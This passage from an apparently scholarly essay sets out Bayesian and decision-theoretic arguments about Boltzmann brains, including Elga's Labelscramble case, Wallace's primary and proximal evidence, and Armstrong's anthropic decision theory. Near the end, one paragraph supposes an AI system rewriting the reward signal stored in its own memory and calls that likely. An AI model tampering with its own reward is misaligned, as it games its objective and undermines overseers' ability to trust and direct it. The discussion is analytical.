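In an invented example, there are 10 orderly experiences and 990 disordered ones, with n = 1 and p = 1,000. Your experience has a probability of 0.1 without Boltzmann brains and about 0.001 with them. If you gave the two theories equal credence beforehand, your credence in domination should fall to about 1%.

This calculation doesn't assume that you are an ordinary observer, so W's replies to S don't affect it. It also doesn't show that you would be an ordinary observer if domination were true, since in the example 1,000 of every 1,001 observers with your experience would then be brains. It supports the belief that you are an ordinary observer only by making domination improbable.

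The formula also limits how much Boltzmann brains can count against a theory. In the example, the factor never exceeds 100, however large p becomes, so a theory in which Boltzmann brains dominate would still be more probable than its rival if its prior were more than 100 times as high. Page expects the real limit to be so high that this won't matter, and a rough estimate supports that. De Simone and colleagues put the information in a brain at about 10^16 bits. If an orderly experience requires one in every thousand of those bits to have a particular value, the limit is 2^(10^13), which is too large for any plausible difference in simplicity between two cosmological theories to outweigh.

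The argument's assumption about self-location is much less secure. Page compares you with all the observers in a theory, including those whose experiences are nothing like yours, which amounts to self-sampling. Maggiani points out in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains* that other rules can reverse the result. Under self-indication, even a medieval peasant looking at a cloud of a particular shape would have overwhelming evidence for Boltzmann brains, because so many of these brains would share the experience. Maggiani treats this as a reason to set such rules aside, since a skeptical conclusion that any experience would support has little to do with cosmology.

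The argument also depends on the disordered brains having experiences. If Saad's tracking theory of consciousness is right, lone brains have none, and the only fluctuated observers with experiences live in regions large and stable enough for orderly perception. N_D would then be much smaller, and your orderly experience would be much weaker evidence against domination. So a theory that implies you are not a lone brain can make it harder to rule out that you are on a Boltzmann planet.

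### The Labelscramble pill

Page's argument concerns whether domination is improbable. Elga asks whether a belief in it would be unstable, and starts with a simpler case. You swallow a pill from a bottle that you are fairly sure contains aspirin. Then you read the label, which appears to describe Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles.

Your only reason to think you took Labelscramble is something you read, which you can't trust if you took it. If you didn't take it, you can trust what you read, which implies that you did. Neither belief seems stable, but Bayes's rule gives a definite answer once you specify your earlier credences. Elga works through three versions of the case.

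In Version 1, you were certain beforehand that the bottle had an accurate label, that Labelscramble was the only hallucinogen around, and that your eyesight was otherwise perfect. If the bottle had contained aspirin, you would have read "aspirin". You could seem to read "Labelscramble" only by taking it and having a hallucination that happened to match the real label. You should therefore be certain that you took it. This conclusion depends on what you already knew about when you could have such an impression, so you can reach it without trusting your eyes.

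In Version 2, you began with a little credence in each of many "fishy" hypotheses, such as that someone put the wrong label on the bottle, that your eyes are failing, or that you took some other hallucinogen. Suppose there are 100 of these, including Labelscramble, each with a prior of 0.001. Each gives a probability of one in a thousand to what you read, and the hypothesis that nothing is wrong gives it one in a billion. (These numbers are not Elga's.) You should become almost certain that something is wrong without knowing what it is. Your credence that something is wrong should rise from 0.1 to more than 0.9999, but your credence in Labelscramble should rise only from 0.001 to about 0.01.

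In Version 3, a mislabeled bottle always carries the label of some real drug, but Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters. Even with an alphabet of only 27 characters, there are about 10^143 such strings, almost all gibberish. If there are 10,000 real drugs, a wrong label is about 10^139 times as likely as Labelscramble to produce the text you saw. Reading "Labelscramble" is therefore almost conclusive evidence that you did not take that drug. Page reasons the same way, but about disordered experiences instead of gibberish labels.

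### A small universe or a large one

Elga then applies the method to cosmology. If the indifference principle is false, you can believe without instability that you are an ordinary human in a large universe full of Boltzmann brains. If the principle is true, that combination becomes very improbable, and two main hypotheses remain. Under the small-universe hypothesis, there are no Boltzmann brains, and you are an ordinary human with misleading evidence for a large universe. Under the large-universe hypothesis, there are many Boltzmann brains, and you are one of them. Your evidence could also be misleading because you are a brain in a vat, insane, or the victim of a conspiracy in which every scientist is an actor.

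The table uses invented numbers to compare three assignments. In each, the small-universe and large-universe hypotheses start with a credence of 0.45 each, and 100 other deceptions start with 0.001 each. The middle columns give the probability of your present evidence under each hypothesis.

| Assumption | Small universe | Large universe | Each other deception | What you should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
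| Boltzmann brains' experiences are extremely varied | 10^(−20) | 10^(−40) | 10^(−25) | The universe is small and you are human (nearly 1) |
| Evidence for a large universe is extremely strong, but other deceptions explain it better | 10^(−50) | 10^(−40) | 10^(−37) | Some other deception (0.996) |
| As above, but other deceptions explain it worse | 10^(−50) | 10^(−40) | 10^(−45) | You are a Boltzmann brain (nearly 1) |

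Under the first assignment, which Elga finds plausible, your confidence that you are human doesn't lead you back to believing in a large universe. Your evidence was surprising to get in a small universe, but it would have been vastly more surprising as a random experience. Under the second, you have no good idea which deception is real, but your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain is only about 0.004. Only the third seems to require instability. Elga considers this assignment very implausible, but finds no instability even here, because your reason for thinking that you are a Boltzmann brain is that your experience was most likely to occur if you were one. As in Version 1 of the pill case, that reason doesn't depend on your evidence being accurate.

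Elga says that these patterns don't cover every possibility, but the result also holds beyond them. For any coherent priors and likelihoods that give your evidence nonzero probability, Bayes's rule produces one set of final credences, without requiring you to start over. The apparent loop comes from treating the evidence as accurate at one step and as worthless at the next.

Part of Carroll's worry remains. If you are a fluctuation, your ability to reason may be as unreliable as your memories, and every Bayesian calculation depends on that ability. But Carroll's argument depends on it too. Someone who doubts all reasoning can't use the five steps to reject domination, so the worry is no reason to prefer the remedy to Bayes's rule.

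Simple updating also cannot always handle distrust of memory, as Elga noted in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* (2024), an earlier draft. Two roads lead to Shangri-La, and everyone who arrives by road A has that memory replaced by a false memory of road B. A traveler who knows this tosses a fair coin to choose a road, takes road B, and is certain of it until she enters the city. Once inside, she should be only 50% sure, because she would have the same memory either way. But Bayes's rule can never reduce a credence of 1. Elga proposes that she "bracket" the memory, which means returning to her earlier credences and updating on the fact that she has this memory impression, without assuming that it is true. The calculation in the table similarly avoids the problem by starting from credences held before any evidence and updating them on present experience.

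In the same draft, Elga also rejects an attempt to use instability to protect ordinary science. Sinan Dogramaci argued in 2020 that the belief that you are a Boltzmann brain depends entirely on scientific evidence, so it can't give you a reason to discard that evidence. On his view, you could therefore accept that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains and still trust that you are human. Elga agrees that confidence in being a Boltzmann brain would be unreasonable here, but denies that all your beliefs can stay as they were. As in Version 2, the reasonable response may be to suspect that something is wrong without settling on an explanation.

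### Evidence and records of evidence

In *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, the philosopher David Wallace (2022) explains what goes wrong in step 1, where astronomy is supposed to support domination. He distinguishes primary evidence, which bears directly on a theory, from proximal evidence, which is our evidence that the primary evidence exists. The brightness of distant exploding stars is primary evidence about dark energy. A cosmologist has mostly proximal evidence, such as records and other people's testimony.

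For example, suppose a survey of exploding stars has a 0.9 probability of getting a certain result if a theory with domination is true, and a 0.1 probability if its rival is true. The result would then favor domination by nine to one. But you have only an article that reports the result. If the rival is true, the article is reliable, and the probability that you would read this report is 0.1. If domination is true, the article is almost certainly a fluctuation not based on any survey, and this report might be one of a thousand equally likely texts. The probability that you would read it is then 0.001, so the article favors the rival by a hundred to one.

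The nine-to-one advantage disappears because the fluctuated text doesn't depend on how bright the stars were. The exact figure for the text hardly matters. Wallace concludes that the apparent evidence for self-undermining theories doesn't support them. This preserves the most convincing part of Carroll's argument without a new rule about priors, but leaves open how probable a theory in which Boltzmann brains dominate was before anyone looked at the sky.

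### What the argument takes as given

Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, find that the standard argument that we are Boltzmann brains is circular. That argument starts from the laws of physics and our present data. But laws connect the state of the world at different times, so present data alone can't support them. You also need to know how past experiments began, which requires trusting records. If you trust them, they are evidence that you are not a Boltzmann brain, but if you don't, you have no reason to accept the laws that predict Boltzmann brains. A forerunner, *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024), likewise concluded that the standard argument contradicts itself.

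Wolpert and colleagues also treat the universe's entropy as a random process that follows the same rules forward and backward in time. To calculate the probable past entropy, you first have to fix its value at one or more moments, and the rules don't determine which. Fixing a low value only at the big bang gives the past hypothesis and the second law, while fixing one only at the present implies that you are a Boltzmann brain. Wolpert and colleagues think a good Bayesian should use both values, since we know the present entropy at least as well as the entropy of the early universe. For suitable values, this rules out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis as they define it. It may also imply that entropy was slightly higher in the very recent past than it is now.

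They apply the same care to instability. Let A be the claim that your records are reliable and B the claim that you are a Boltzmann brain. Suppose you think that B is 99% likely if A is true, and that A is 1% likely if B is true. The probability that both are true is then 0.99 × P(A) and also 0.01 × P(B), so

P(A) = P(B) / 99

Your credence that your records are reliable can't be higher than about 1%. If you are also 90% sure that they are reliable, your credences are inconsistent and at least one has to change. The inconsistency doesn't determine which, so it doesn't show that B is false.

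This is a sound objection to anyone who treats instability as a disproof of domination, but Carroll doesn't. It is more damaging to the remedy of ruling out domination beforehand, because Wallace's analysis offers another way to remove the contradiction, which is to deny that reliable-looking astronomical records support domination.

Wolpert and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids the instability. Suppose the universe fluctuated down to its lowest entropy in 1000 CE and entropy has risen ever since. All records from the last thousand years would then be reliable, including those of every modern physics experiment, so you could believe this variant without doubting the experimental evidence.

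The variant shows that not every fluctuation hypothesis undermines all of science, but a cosmological theory with domination would still lose its astronomical support. Much of the evidence for dark energy is light that seems to have traveled for billions of years, and under the variant none of it could have started before the fluctuation. Domination would also make the variant very improbable, because a fluctuation that reached its lowest entropy a thousand years ago is far rarer than one that is at its lowest now. To believe the variant, you would need a separate reason to choose that date.

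### A theory with a limited range

Maggiani's less dramatic explanation of why our best cosmology seems to predict domination is that ΛCDM doesn't apply to such long times. Physicists call a theory effective if it works well within a certain range but gives way to a deeper theory outside it. You can treat metal as continuous for many purposes, but not at about 0.1 nanometers, where it consists of separate atoms. Quantum field theory, the basis of particle physics, gives infinite answers if you extend its calculations to arbitrarily short distances, so physicists stop at some small distance and leave the rest to a theory they don't yet have.

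Maggiani thinks ΛCDM resembles quantum field theory in three ways. It breaks down when extended far enough, because the evidence for it would then be worthless. The times involved are far beyond any we can observe. And possible deeper theories, or completions, avoid the problem. One is vacuum decay. Another is phantom energy, a form of dark energy whose density grows until the expansion tears apart galaxies, atoms and finally space itself. This "Big Rip" would happen long before Boltzmann brains could form.

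On this view, you can accept ΛCDM as an account of the past 13.8 billion years while giving low credence to the claim that it holds forever. That claim has a low prior because it is one specific theory among many, and the evidence can't raise its probability much, for the reason Wallace gives. The same observations can support a completion of ΛCDM in which Boltzmann brains don't dominate in the usual way that evidence supports a theory.

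The comparison with quantum field theory is weaker than it looks. Quantum field theory is itself defective at short distances, where it gives infinite answers, whereas ΛCDM's late-time prediction of an empty universe that keeps expanding makes sense. The trouble arises only when someone asks what an observer in that universe should believe. But Maggiani's conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison. Nobody has tested ΛCDM over e^(10^66) years, so its success so far is poor evidence about what happens on that timescale.

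The proposal also can't show that domination is improbable overall. Some completions of ΛCDM produce Boltzmann brains and others don't, and a theory's limited range doesn't determine which kind is right. Maggiani acknowledges that the theories with domination might have a substantial combined prior even if each one has a low prior. To be confident that you aren't a Boltzmann brain, you still need to assume that the combined prior is low. Maggiani regards defending that assumption as part of the old problem of skepticism rather than a new problem created by cosmology.

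### Excluding theories beforehand

A low combined prior is a weaker requirement than Carroll's remedy. No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. Maggiani allows that people could in some circumstances have direct evidence of Boltzmann brains. If instruments kept recording brains that formed out of empty space, someone with a prior of zero would have to look for another explanation forever.

Maggiani also reports an objection from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, who argues that instability alone doesn't justify a low prior. For example, you could never have good evidence that a powerful group manipulates all your evidence, including any evidence of the manipulation. But if the group had the means and a motive, the hypothesis might deserve more than a tiny credence.

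Elga objects in the 2024 draft that Carroll's reasons for excluding Boltzmann brains seem to apply equally to other observers with false memories, such as people in computer simulations, which humans might one day be able to create. Suppose engineers plan to build a machine that will create vast numbers of deceived simulated people if its sensors ever detect a nuclear war, and otherwise create none. If you are certain that most observers are not deceived, you have to expect either that something will always stop the engineers from building the machine or that building it will prevent nuclear war, and neither is believable. You could instead exclude every theory under which such a machine is possible, but this would rule out many worlds in which nobody switches one on. Elga calls the objection far from decisive, and Carroll could limit the exclusion to random fluctuations, but he would then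 need a justification that doesn't apply equally to simulations.

It's also hard to find a principled reason to favor an orderly past before considering the evidence. In *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, Dogramaci (2026) grants that your evidence includes ordinary facts about your surroundings and your recent past. As with Williamson's view of evidence, this rules out that you are a lone brain, but not that you live in a Boltzmann bubble, a fluctuated region large enough to contain everything you have directly observed. If you start by treating all microstates as equally likely, your evidence makes such a bubble far more probable than a low-entropy big bang.

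To avoid this, you need a different prior, and Dogramaci points out that evidence alone can't justify choosing it, because you need a prior to weigh any evidence. The natural justification is simplicity. A low-entropy beginning is a simpler hypothesis than "there was no such beginning, but everything looks as if there was". But Chen (2020), in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, offers a better rival, on which the universe began in equilibrium and then had the smallest fluctuation that would produce the entropy and the patterns we see around us, such as the fact that a shoebox with a left shoe in it usually contains a right one too. The definition of this fluctuation refers to what a low-entropy beginning would have produced, but this doesn't make the fluctuation itself more complicated, just as an event that you can describe only as the cause of another event may be as simple as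 its effect.

Dogramaci concludes that, if the laws of physics are the same in both directions of time, no principled argument justifies belief in a low-entropy past without also leading to skepticism about the future. If that is right, it counts against deriving Carroll's exclusion of theories dominated by Boltzmann brains from a general theory of rational priors, but not against the practical reasons he also gives for excluding them. Cosmologists can reasonably decide not to work on theories that would make their data worthless, and a designer might build a similar restriction into an agent, but these practical reasons are not evidence that the theories are false.

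Dogramaci also considers denying that the laws of physics are the same in both directions of time. This would remove the argument that entropy was probably higher in the past. But Dogramaci finds it odd to draw such a specific scientific conclusion only from a refusal to be a skeptic. The same doubt applies to Carroll's advice that cosmologists keep changing a model until it no longer predicts domination.

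## Would an agent that might be a Boltzmann brain plan only for the moment?

An agent that might be a Boltzmann brain would usually still plan beyond the moment. If it gives real weight to that possibility, it has a reason to favor whatever it can have within about a second, but seldom a reason to change how it ranks everything later. How much the reason to favor the immediate matters depends on what the agent values and on whether it chooses for itself alone or for all its copies together. Far more has been written about what to believe if Boltzmann brains dominate than about what to do, and most of the discussion of planning has been on internet forums. The calculations below are the writer's own unless otherwise credited.

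### Weights or chocolate

In one online discussion, a participant offered a choice between lifting weights and eating chocolate for the next hour. The benefits of lifting weights come later than the pleasure of chocolate, so if you expect to dissolve when the hour ends, "why not eat the chocolate?" Somebody replied that a Boltzmann brain would be gone within a microsecond, so anyone who really has an hour to fill is almost certainly not one and should lift the weights. The response was that in a universe at maximum entropy, a fluctuation that lasts an hour is still more common than life on Earth.

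The forum post *Momentism ethics for Boltzmann brains* advises anyone who starts to wonder whether they are a Boltzmann brain to relax and enjoy the moment, because doing so has a positive expected value. It does, but so do most of the things an ordinary observer would have to give up to follow that advice. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) similarly advised people who might be living in a computer simulation to "live more for today" and care less about others. The case for living for the moment is much stronger for a Boltzmann brain, though, because a simulated person might still have years to live.

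The usual reply is that a Boltzmann brain can't affect anything, so its choices don't matter. In *A Boltzmann brain question*, one commenter marks "I am a Boltzmann brain" as false without estimating its probability, since no decision based on it could have consequences. *The (Boltzmann) Brain-In-A-Jar* turns this into a rule that you should ignore any possible world in which your actions make no difference to what you value. Suppose you are on a runaway train heading for a cliff, with one button marked "eject" and another marked "self-destruct painfully", and you know there is a 50% chance that both buttons are fake. You should still press "eject", even if the chance is 99% or nobody can estimate it.

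The rule is correct for the train. If the buttons are fake, you get the same result whichever one you press, so that possibility adds the same amount to the expected value of each choice and doesn't affect which is best. But the rule doesn't quite fit a Boltzmann brain. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that a brain with a fraction of a second left could spend it on the most pleasant thoughts available. If those thoughts have any value, the brain's choice still matters.

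The rule also concerns actions, and gives no reason to change a belief. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann brains* (2026) objected that nobody should believe they are a Boltzmann brain, because the belief is useless if true and harmful if false. Yudkowsky replied that deciding it would be useful to believe you will win the lottery does not make you win. An agent can keep a credence of 0.9 that it is a Boltzmann brain and still choose its actions for the case where it is not.

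*Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?* (2010) recalls David Hume's view that we must act as though the external world exists even though we cannot prove it. The paper rejects any theory under which we should be Boltzmann brains, on the grounds that such a theory stops us from following Hume. If the powerlessness reply is right, the paper doesn't need to reject the theory for this reason, since an agent can act as though the world exists without first ruling the theory out.

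### The weight of a later payoff

The disagreement becomes easier to settle with a formula. Let p be the agent's credence that it is a Boltzmann brain, and let S(t) be the chance that such a brain is still working after a time t. To keep things simple, assume that an ordinary observer is certain to live long enough to collect a payoff, and that a brain still working at time t would collect it too. The payoff then has the weight

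w(t) = (1 − p) + p × S(t)

For a payoff right now, S is 1 and so is the weight. A bare brain in cold, empty space would stop working almost at once. If that takes about a second, then S(t) is close to zero for anything later, and the weight drops to 1 − p. So an immediate payoff b beats a later payoff B if

b > (1 − p) B

With p = 0.5, a later payoff has to be more than twice as large as an immediate one to be worth waiting for. With p = 0.999999, it has to be more than a million times as large. If p falls short of 1 by only e^(−10^122), the share of ordinary observers in universe B, it has to be more than e^(10^122) times as large, and no later payoff in an ordinary life could be. Even an act that gave a pleasant century to each of 10^124 ordinary observers, the most Carroll allows for, would produce only about e^307 pleasant seconds.

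The one-second figure is an assumption. A brain may take far longer to crumble, but a frozen brain gains nothing, so S(t) depends on how long the brain works, not how long it stays intact. Carroll thinks a brain that is conscious after it forms was probably also conscious while it was forming, with its sense of time reversed. If so, the brain experiences both halves of its life as running from the moment of lowest entropy toward breakdown, and neither half has a longer future.

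### How long the tail stays flat

For moderate values of p, the formula has little effect on long-term planning. A payoff tomorrow and a payoff in thirty years both have a weight of 1 − p, so the agent's preference between them doesn't change, and neither does its planning horizon. The rewards of lifting weights and eating chocolate both come after the drop to 1 − p, because even unwrapping a chocolate bar, eating some and enjoying it takes more than a second. Only payoffs that an agent can have immediately, within itself, gain relative weight from the possibility that it is a Boltzmann brain.

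This stops being true when p is extremely close to 1, because S(t) never reaches zero. Some fluctuations include a body and a room, so they last longer. By Carroll's estimate, each gram of matter lowers the entropy by about 10^66. A person and a roomful of air together weigh about 100 kilograms, so the chance that a fluctuation with your experiences includes both, and can therefore last an hour, is about e^(−10^71). Lasting thirty years also requires a planet and a star, which lowers the chance to about e^(−10^99). These chances are negligible compared with 1 − p if 1 − p is one in a million, but they are far larger than 1 − p if it is e^(−10^122).

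| Credence that the universe is B and not A | 1 − p | Weight of a payoff in an hour | Weight of a payoff in thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99.9999% | 10^(−6) | 10^(−6) | 10^(−6) |
| 100% | e^(−10^122) | e^(−10^71) | e^(−10^99) |

The table uses the indifference principle, so p is roughly the agent's credence in universe B. In the first two rows, an agent choosing how to spend an hour should lift weights, as the second participant in the discussion argued, because if it survives the hour, it is almost certainly ordinary. In the third row, it should eat the chocolate, because nearly every observer who survives the hour is in a fluctuated room with nothing to look forward to afterward, and each nearer payoff outweighs every later one by an enormous factor.

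So the argument for chocolate depends on the agent being certain of the cosmology. Its credence in universe A would have to be below about e^(−10^71), which no astronomical evidence could justify. But the self-indication assumption does lead to a credence that low, because it makes an agent that knows only its own experience almost certain of universe B.

### Plans that the agent will not keep

Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now compared with every later time. Economists describe impatient people with a formula of the same form, which gives the present full weight and all later times the same fixed fraction. An agent with present bias makes plans and then breaks them.

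Suppose that at noon tomorrow you will be able either to lose yourself in a pleasant memory, worth 6 units to you on the spot, or to get on with a task that will bring you 10 units next month. Your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain is 0.5. Tonight both payoffs are in the future and both get a weight of 0.5:

- memory: 0.5 × 6 = 3
- task: 0.5 × 10 = 5

You therefore plan to do the task. At noon the memory is available immediately and gets its full weight, while the task still gets 0.5:

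- memory: 1 × 6 = 6
- task: 0.5 × 10 = 5

Now you prefer the memory, although you have learned nothing new and neither payoff has changed. This happens whenever p is above 0.4.

The reversal depends on p still being 0.5 at noon, and it will be, because a memory of having lasted the night is no evidence that you did. Tonight you can reason that if you still exist tomorrow, you must be ordinary and should do the task, but when tomorrow comes you will have to ask again whether you are ordinary.

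An ordinary risk of death doesn't have this effect. If you have a 1% chance of dying each day, the weight of a payoff falls by 1% for each day you have to wait. Two payoffs a month apart keep the same relative weight however close they get, so you never change your mind about which you prefer. For an agent that might be a brain, all the danger lies in the next second, and this remains true as each second passes.

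An ordinary observer loses units this way. If the same choice came up every second of an eight-hour day, she would choose the memory 28,800 times and collect 172,800 units instead of 288,000. The night before, she would have given up as many as 2 units on the spot, for each choice, to make the memory unavailable.

### What the agent values

The closest published precedent for this calculation is *Boltzmann brain decision theory*, a post by Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong splits an agent's preferences into U, its goals for the world, and H, its own happiness. If P is the probability that the agent is a Boltzmann brain and H_B is the happiness an action would bring to such a brain, the action's expected value is

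P × H_B + (1 − P) × (U + H)

Armstrong omits the brain's effect on U because he assumes that a brain lasting ten seconds or less has practically no influence on the world.

If an agent doesn't value happiness and wants only to bring about some lasting change, such as a cure for a disease, both H terms disappear, which leaves (1 − P) × U. Multiplying every option's value by the same positive number doesn't change the options' order, so the agent makes the same plans at P = 0.999999 as at P = 0. The powerlessness reply works perfectly in this case, unless the agent is completely certain that it lives in universe B. Most observers there who have any lasting influence live on fluctuated planets, so the agent would have to plan as if it did too.

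P also has to be less than 1 in the agent's own arithmetic. The standard 64-bit computer format for decimals cannot represent a number between 1 and about 1 − 10^(−16). A program that stored P this way would round 1 − e^(−10^122) up to exactly 1, and every plan would then have a value of zero. It could avoid this by storing the logarithm of 1 − P, which is about −10^122, a number the same format can represent.

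*The (Boltzmann) Brain-In-A-Jar* predicts that AI systems will never have "existential Boltzmann crises", because their designers will probably make them ignore states in which their actions don't matter. By the formula above, whether this prediction holds depends on what the system values. Suppose it values a reward signal, which is a number stored in its own memory that it can change directly. A fluctuated copy of the system could also change the number, in much less than a second, so the system's actions would matter even if it were a Boltzmann brain. At p = 0.5, the system would change the number unless working normally offered more than twice the reward.

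If the system can earn reward only by acting in the outside world, it has no way to get reward immediately, so its plans stay the same. A system that could set its own reward might well do so even without considering that it could be a Boltzmann brain. That possibility only means that a smaller immediate reward would be enough to make it do so.

People are somewhere in between. They care about lasting things and also about how they feel, and they have some control over their thoughts from one second to the next. But what they could gain in a single second is small compared with most of what they plan for.

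### One policy for every copy

The agent could ask which policy would be best if all its copies followed it, rather than which observer it is. One participant in the chocolate discussion preferred the weights because any ordinary version of the same person would make the same choice, and those were the ones they cared about. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* likewise recommends thinking of yourself as all of your copies at once.

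*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) works this idea out in detail. It assigns no probabilities to being one copy or another. It uses only the probabilities an outsider would give to each possible world and the fact that identical agents will make identical choices, which Armstrong calls linked decisions.

The main example is the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, they make her forget this and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She doesn't know what day it is, so if she would buy the coupon for £x on one day, she would also buy it for £x on the other.

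If she adds up the profits of all her awakenings, the policy of buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x

and she should pay up to two thirds of a pound. If she averages over her awakenings instead, it is worth

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

and she should pay no more than half a pound. The coin and the coupon are the same, and only the way she values her copies has changed.

The same method applies to Boltzmann brains, although Armstrong's paper doesn't discuss them. Let q be the agent's credence in universe B. Assume there is one ordinary copy of the agent in either universe, and N brains in B whose decisions are linked with its own. If the policy is to enjoy the moment, each copy gets b. If the policy is to plan ahead, the ordinary copy gets B and the brains get nothing. An agent that sums payoffs over its copies should enjoy the moment if

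b (1 + qN) > B

and one that averages them should do so if

b > B [(1 − q) + q / (N + 1)]

Suppose q is only 0.001, and b and B are 6 and 10 as before.

| Linked brains in universe B | Enjoying the moment, summed | Planning ahead, summed | Enjoying the moment, averaged | Planning ahead, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 10 | 6 | 9.99 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 9.99 |
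| 1,000,000 | 6,006 | 10 | 6 | 9.99 |

With averaging, the plan's value stays at or above 9.99 however many brains there are, and the agent would switch only if q rose to about 0.4. With summing, the brains outweigh everything else once there are more than about 667 of them. Universe B has so many that a credence of one in 10^1000 that the universe is B would be more than enough for them to do so.

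Only some brains are linked with the agent, but this makes no difference. If one in 2^(10^16) matches it exactly, as estimated earlier, there are still about e^(10^122) that do. Armstrong similarly concluded in the forum post that the happiness of Boltzmann brains can dominate the decisions of someone who is fairly sure of not being one.

Such an agent hasn't changed its mind about what it is. Armstrong makes the same point about the presumptuous philosopher, who accepts self-indication and is therefore almost certain of living in the universe with more people. A philosopher who adds up the winnings of all the copies making the same bet can reasonably bet at a trillion trillion to one without that certainty, because a win in the larger universe pays out a trillion trillion times.

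Whether copies affect a selfish agent's decisions depends on how selfishness is defined, and Armstrong found it harder to define than altruism. If an agent identifies with whoever has its psychology, and only one such person exists in its world, it bets like an agent that averages. If it identifies only with its own physical body, it bets like an agent that sums. Applied to Boltzmann brains, the first kind of selfishness preserves long-term plans at small values of q, while the second does not.

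One of Armstrong's agents cares only about a single cause, such as making more paperclips or awaiting the Messiah, and gives no weight to its own pleasure. Boltzmann brains do nothing for the cause, so N doesn't affect the agent's decisions, and it carries on as before.

### Which brains a decision can reach

A decision affects only some brains, so the agent can leave the rest out of its sum. Armstrong excludes any brain that lasts just long enough to make a decision, since nothing follows from what it decides. The decision must also cause what the brain experiences next. If a brain decides to be happy but random events immediately cause it intense pain, the decision was useless. Armstrong thinks that brains produced by quantum fluctuations are generally very short-lived and suspects that they don't obey ordinary cause and effect. If no brain meets both conditions, N is zero and the agent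 should plan normally.

Being happy all the time would not make more Boltzmann brains happy, even if a moment of your life might be duplicated in one. Your disposition changes which brains happen to match you, but not what any of them experience.

Armstrong compares this to a blackmail letter from a perfect predictor who always tells the truth. The letter says that your house has termites if and only if you won't send £1,000. Paying determines only whether you are the kind of person who receives such a letter when the house is sound, not whether the house has termites.

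A human's decision can affect Boltzmann brains only if it is linked to theirs, which happens only while she is thinking about them and reasoning as linked brains would. Armstrong concludes that she has a reason to cheer herself up for their sake only at those times. Becoming happier or more altruistic in general would do nothing for them. So a human who sums over copies could still spend nearly all her life on long-term plans. But an agent that worked out the best policy for its copies before every action would always have to take the brains into account.

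Some people would give less weight to the brains. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post would go on preparing dinner instead of meditating on mortality, because dinner helps the versions of the commenter in simple, orderly places, whom the commenter cares about more. Yudkowsky replied that preferences can't explain what anyone sees, just as caring a lot about universes where you win the lottery is no reason to expect to win. That is a good objection to using preferences to explain why the world looks orderly, but preferences can still determine what to do. The difficulty is that, to keep the brains of universe B from outweighing the rest, the commenter would have to care about each of them less than about e^(−10^122) times as much as about an ordinary copy.

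An infinite universe makes the problem worse for an agent that sums payoffs across its copies. Armstrong says that anthropic decision theory can handle infinitely many observers if payoffs are bounded or if there are only finitely many options. The agent here has only two options, enjoying the moment and planning ahead, but that doesn't seem to help. If there are infinitely many ordinary copies and infinitely many linked brains, both options have an infinite total payoff, and the agent needs a measure to compare them.

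### Caring about the brains themselves

An agent might also care how Boltzmann brains fare, whether or not they are its copies. Such an agent would be far-sighted, because nearly all the brains in universe B form in the extremely distant future, and nearly everything it cares about would therefore happen then.

Suppose a second of a brain's experience has value v, positive or negative, and an ordinary observer can do something that has a chance r of preventing N brains from ever forming. The amount at stake is r × N × v. If N is e^(10^122), this would exceed anything people could do for one another, even if r were only one in 10^1000.

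Almost nothing people do could affect the brains, because matter and radiation drift out across the horizon long before the first of them forms. Vacuum decay would affect them by ending the de Sitter phase, but, as Carroll notes, it would also eliminate life as we know it. An agent would therefore have a reason to want our vacuum to decay if it thought the typical brain's experience was bad, and a reason to want the vacuum to last if it thought that experience was good. Most brains would have disordered experiences, if they have any, and nobody knows whether those would be good or bad.

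An agent that doubts it is ordinary loses most of this motive. *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* argues that people who might be in a simulation should be less sure that influencing the far future is vastly better than helping people in the near term. It also discusses Hanson's "leverage penalty", the idea that you should think it very unlikely that you are uniquely placed to affect a huge number of others.

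The indifference principle imposes this penalty automatically. If there are N brains with your evidence and one ordinary observer, your credence that you are the one who can act is 1/(N + 1), so the expected stake is

r × N × v / (N + 1) ≈ r × v

which is less than the value of a single brain's second.

An agent that chooses a policy for all its copies and sums the results applies no such discount, because it never asks which copy it is. It weighs the full r × N × v against the value of having every linked brain enjoy the moment. If the linked brains are one in 2^(10^16) of the total, and a pleasant second is worth about as much as the second prevented, the distant future outweighs the moment whenever r is above 2^(−10^16). Such an agent could ignore both its own next second and the next million years.

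### Whether it would act at all

Plans for the next second still require an agent to trust something. A person who chooses a pleasant memory relies on the choice to bring the memory to mind, and a Boltzmann brain might not work that way. Let c be the chance that a brain's decision has its intended effect. Enjoying the moment then beats planning ahead if

[(1 − p) + p × c] × b > (1 − p) × B

With p = 0.5 and payoffs of 6 and 10, c has to be above two thirds. If c is zero, the condition becomes b > B, which is the same comparison an ordinary observer would make. So an agent that believes a brain would be completely helpless plans as if it were ordinary, because its choice has an effect only if it is. The agent has the most reason to plan only for the moment if a brain would soon die but work reliably until then.

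To be paralyzed, an agent would have to doubt its own knowledge and reasoning, not just suspect that it might be a Boltzmann brain. Carroll calls the idea that all our knowledge fluctuated into our heads "no way to go through life", and an agent that took it completely seriously would have no reason to trust its reasoning about ordinary observers either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* describes such a mind, which starts by treating every possible sequence of observations as equally likely. Whatever it has seen so far, it expects any apparent order to disappear at once. No action looks better to it than any other, over a second or a century, so it has no basis even for choosing the pleasant memory.

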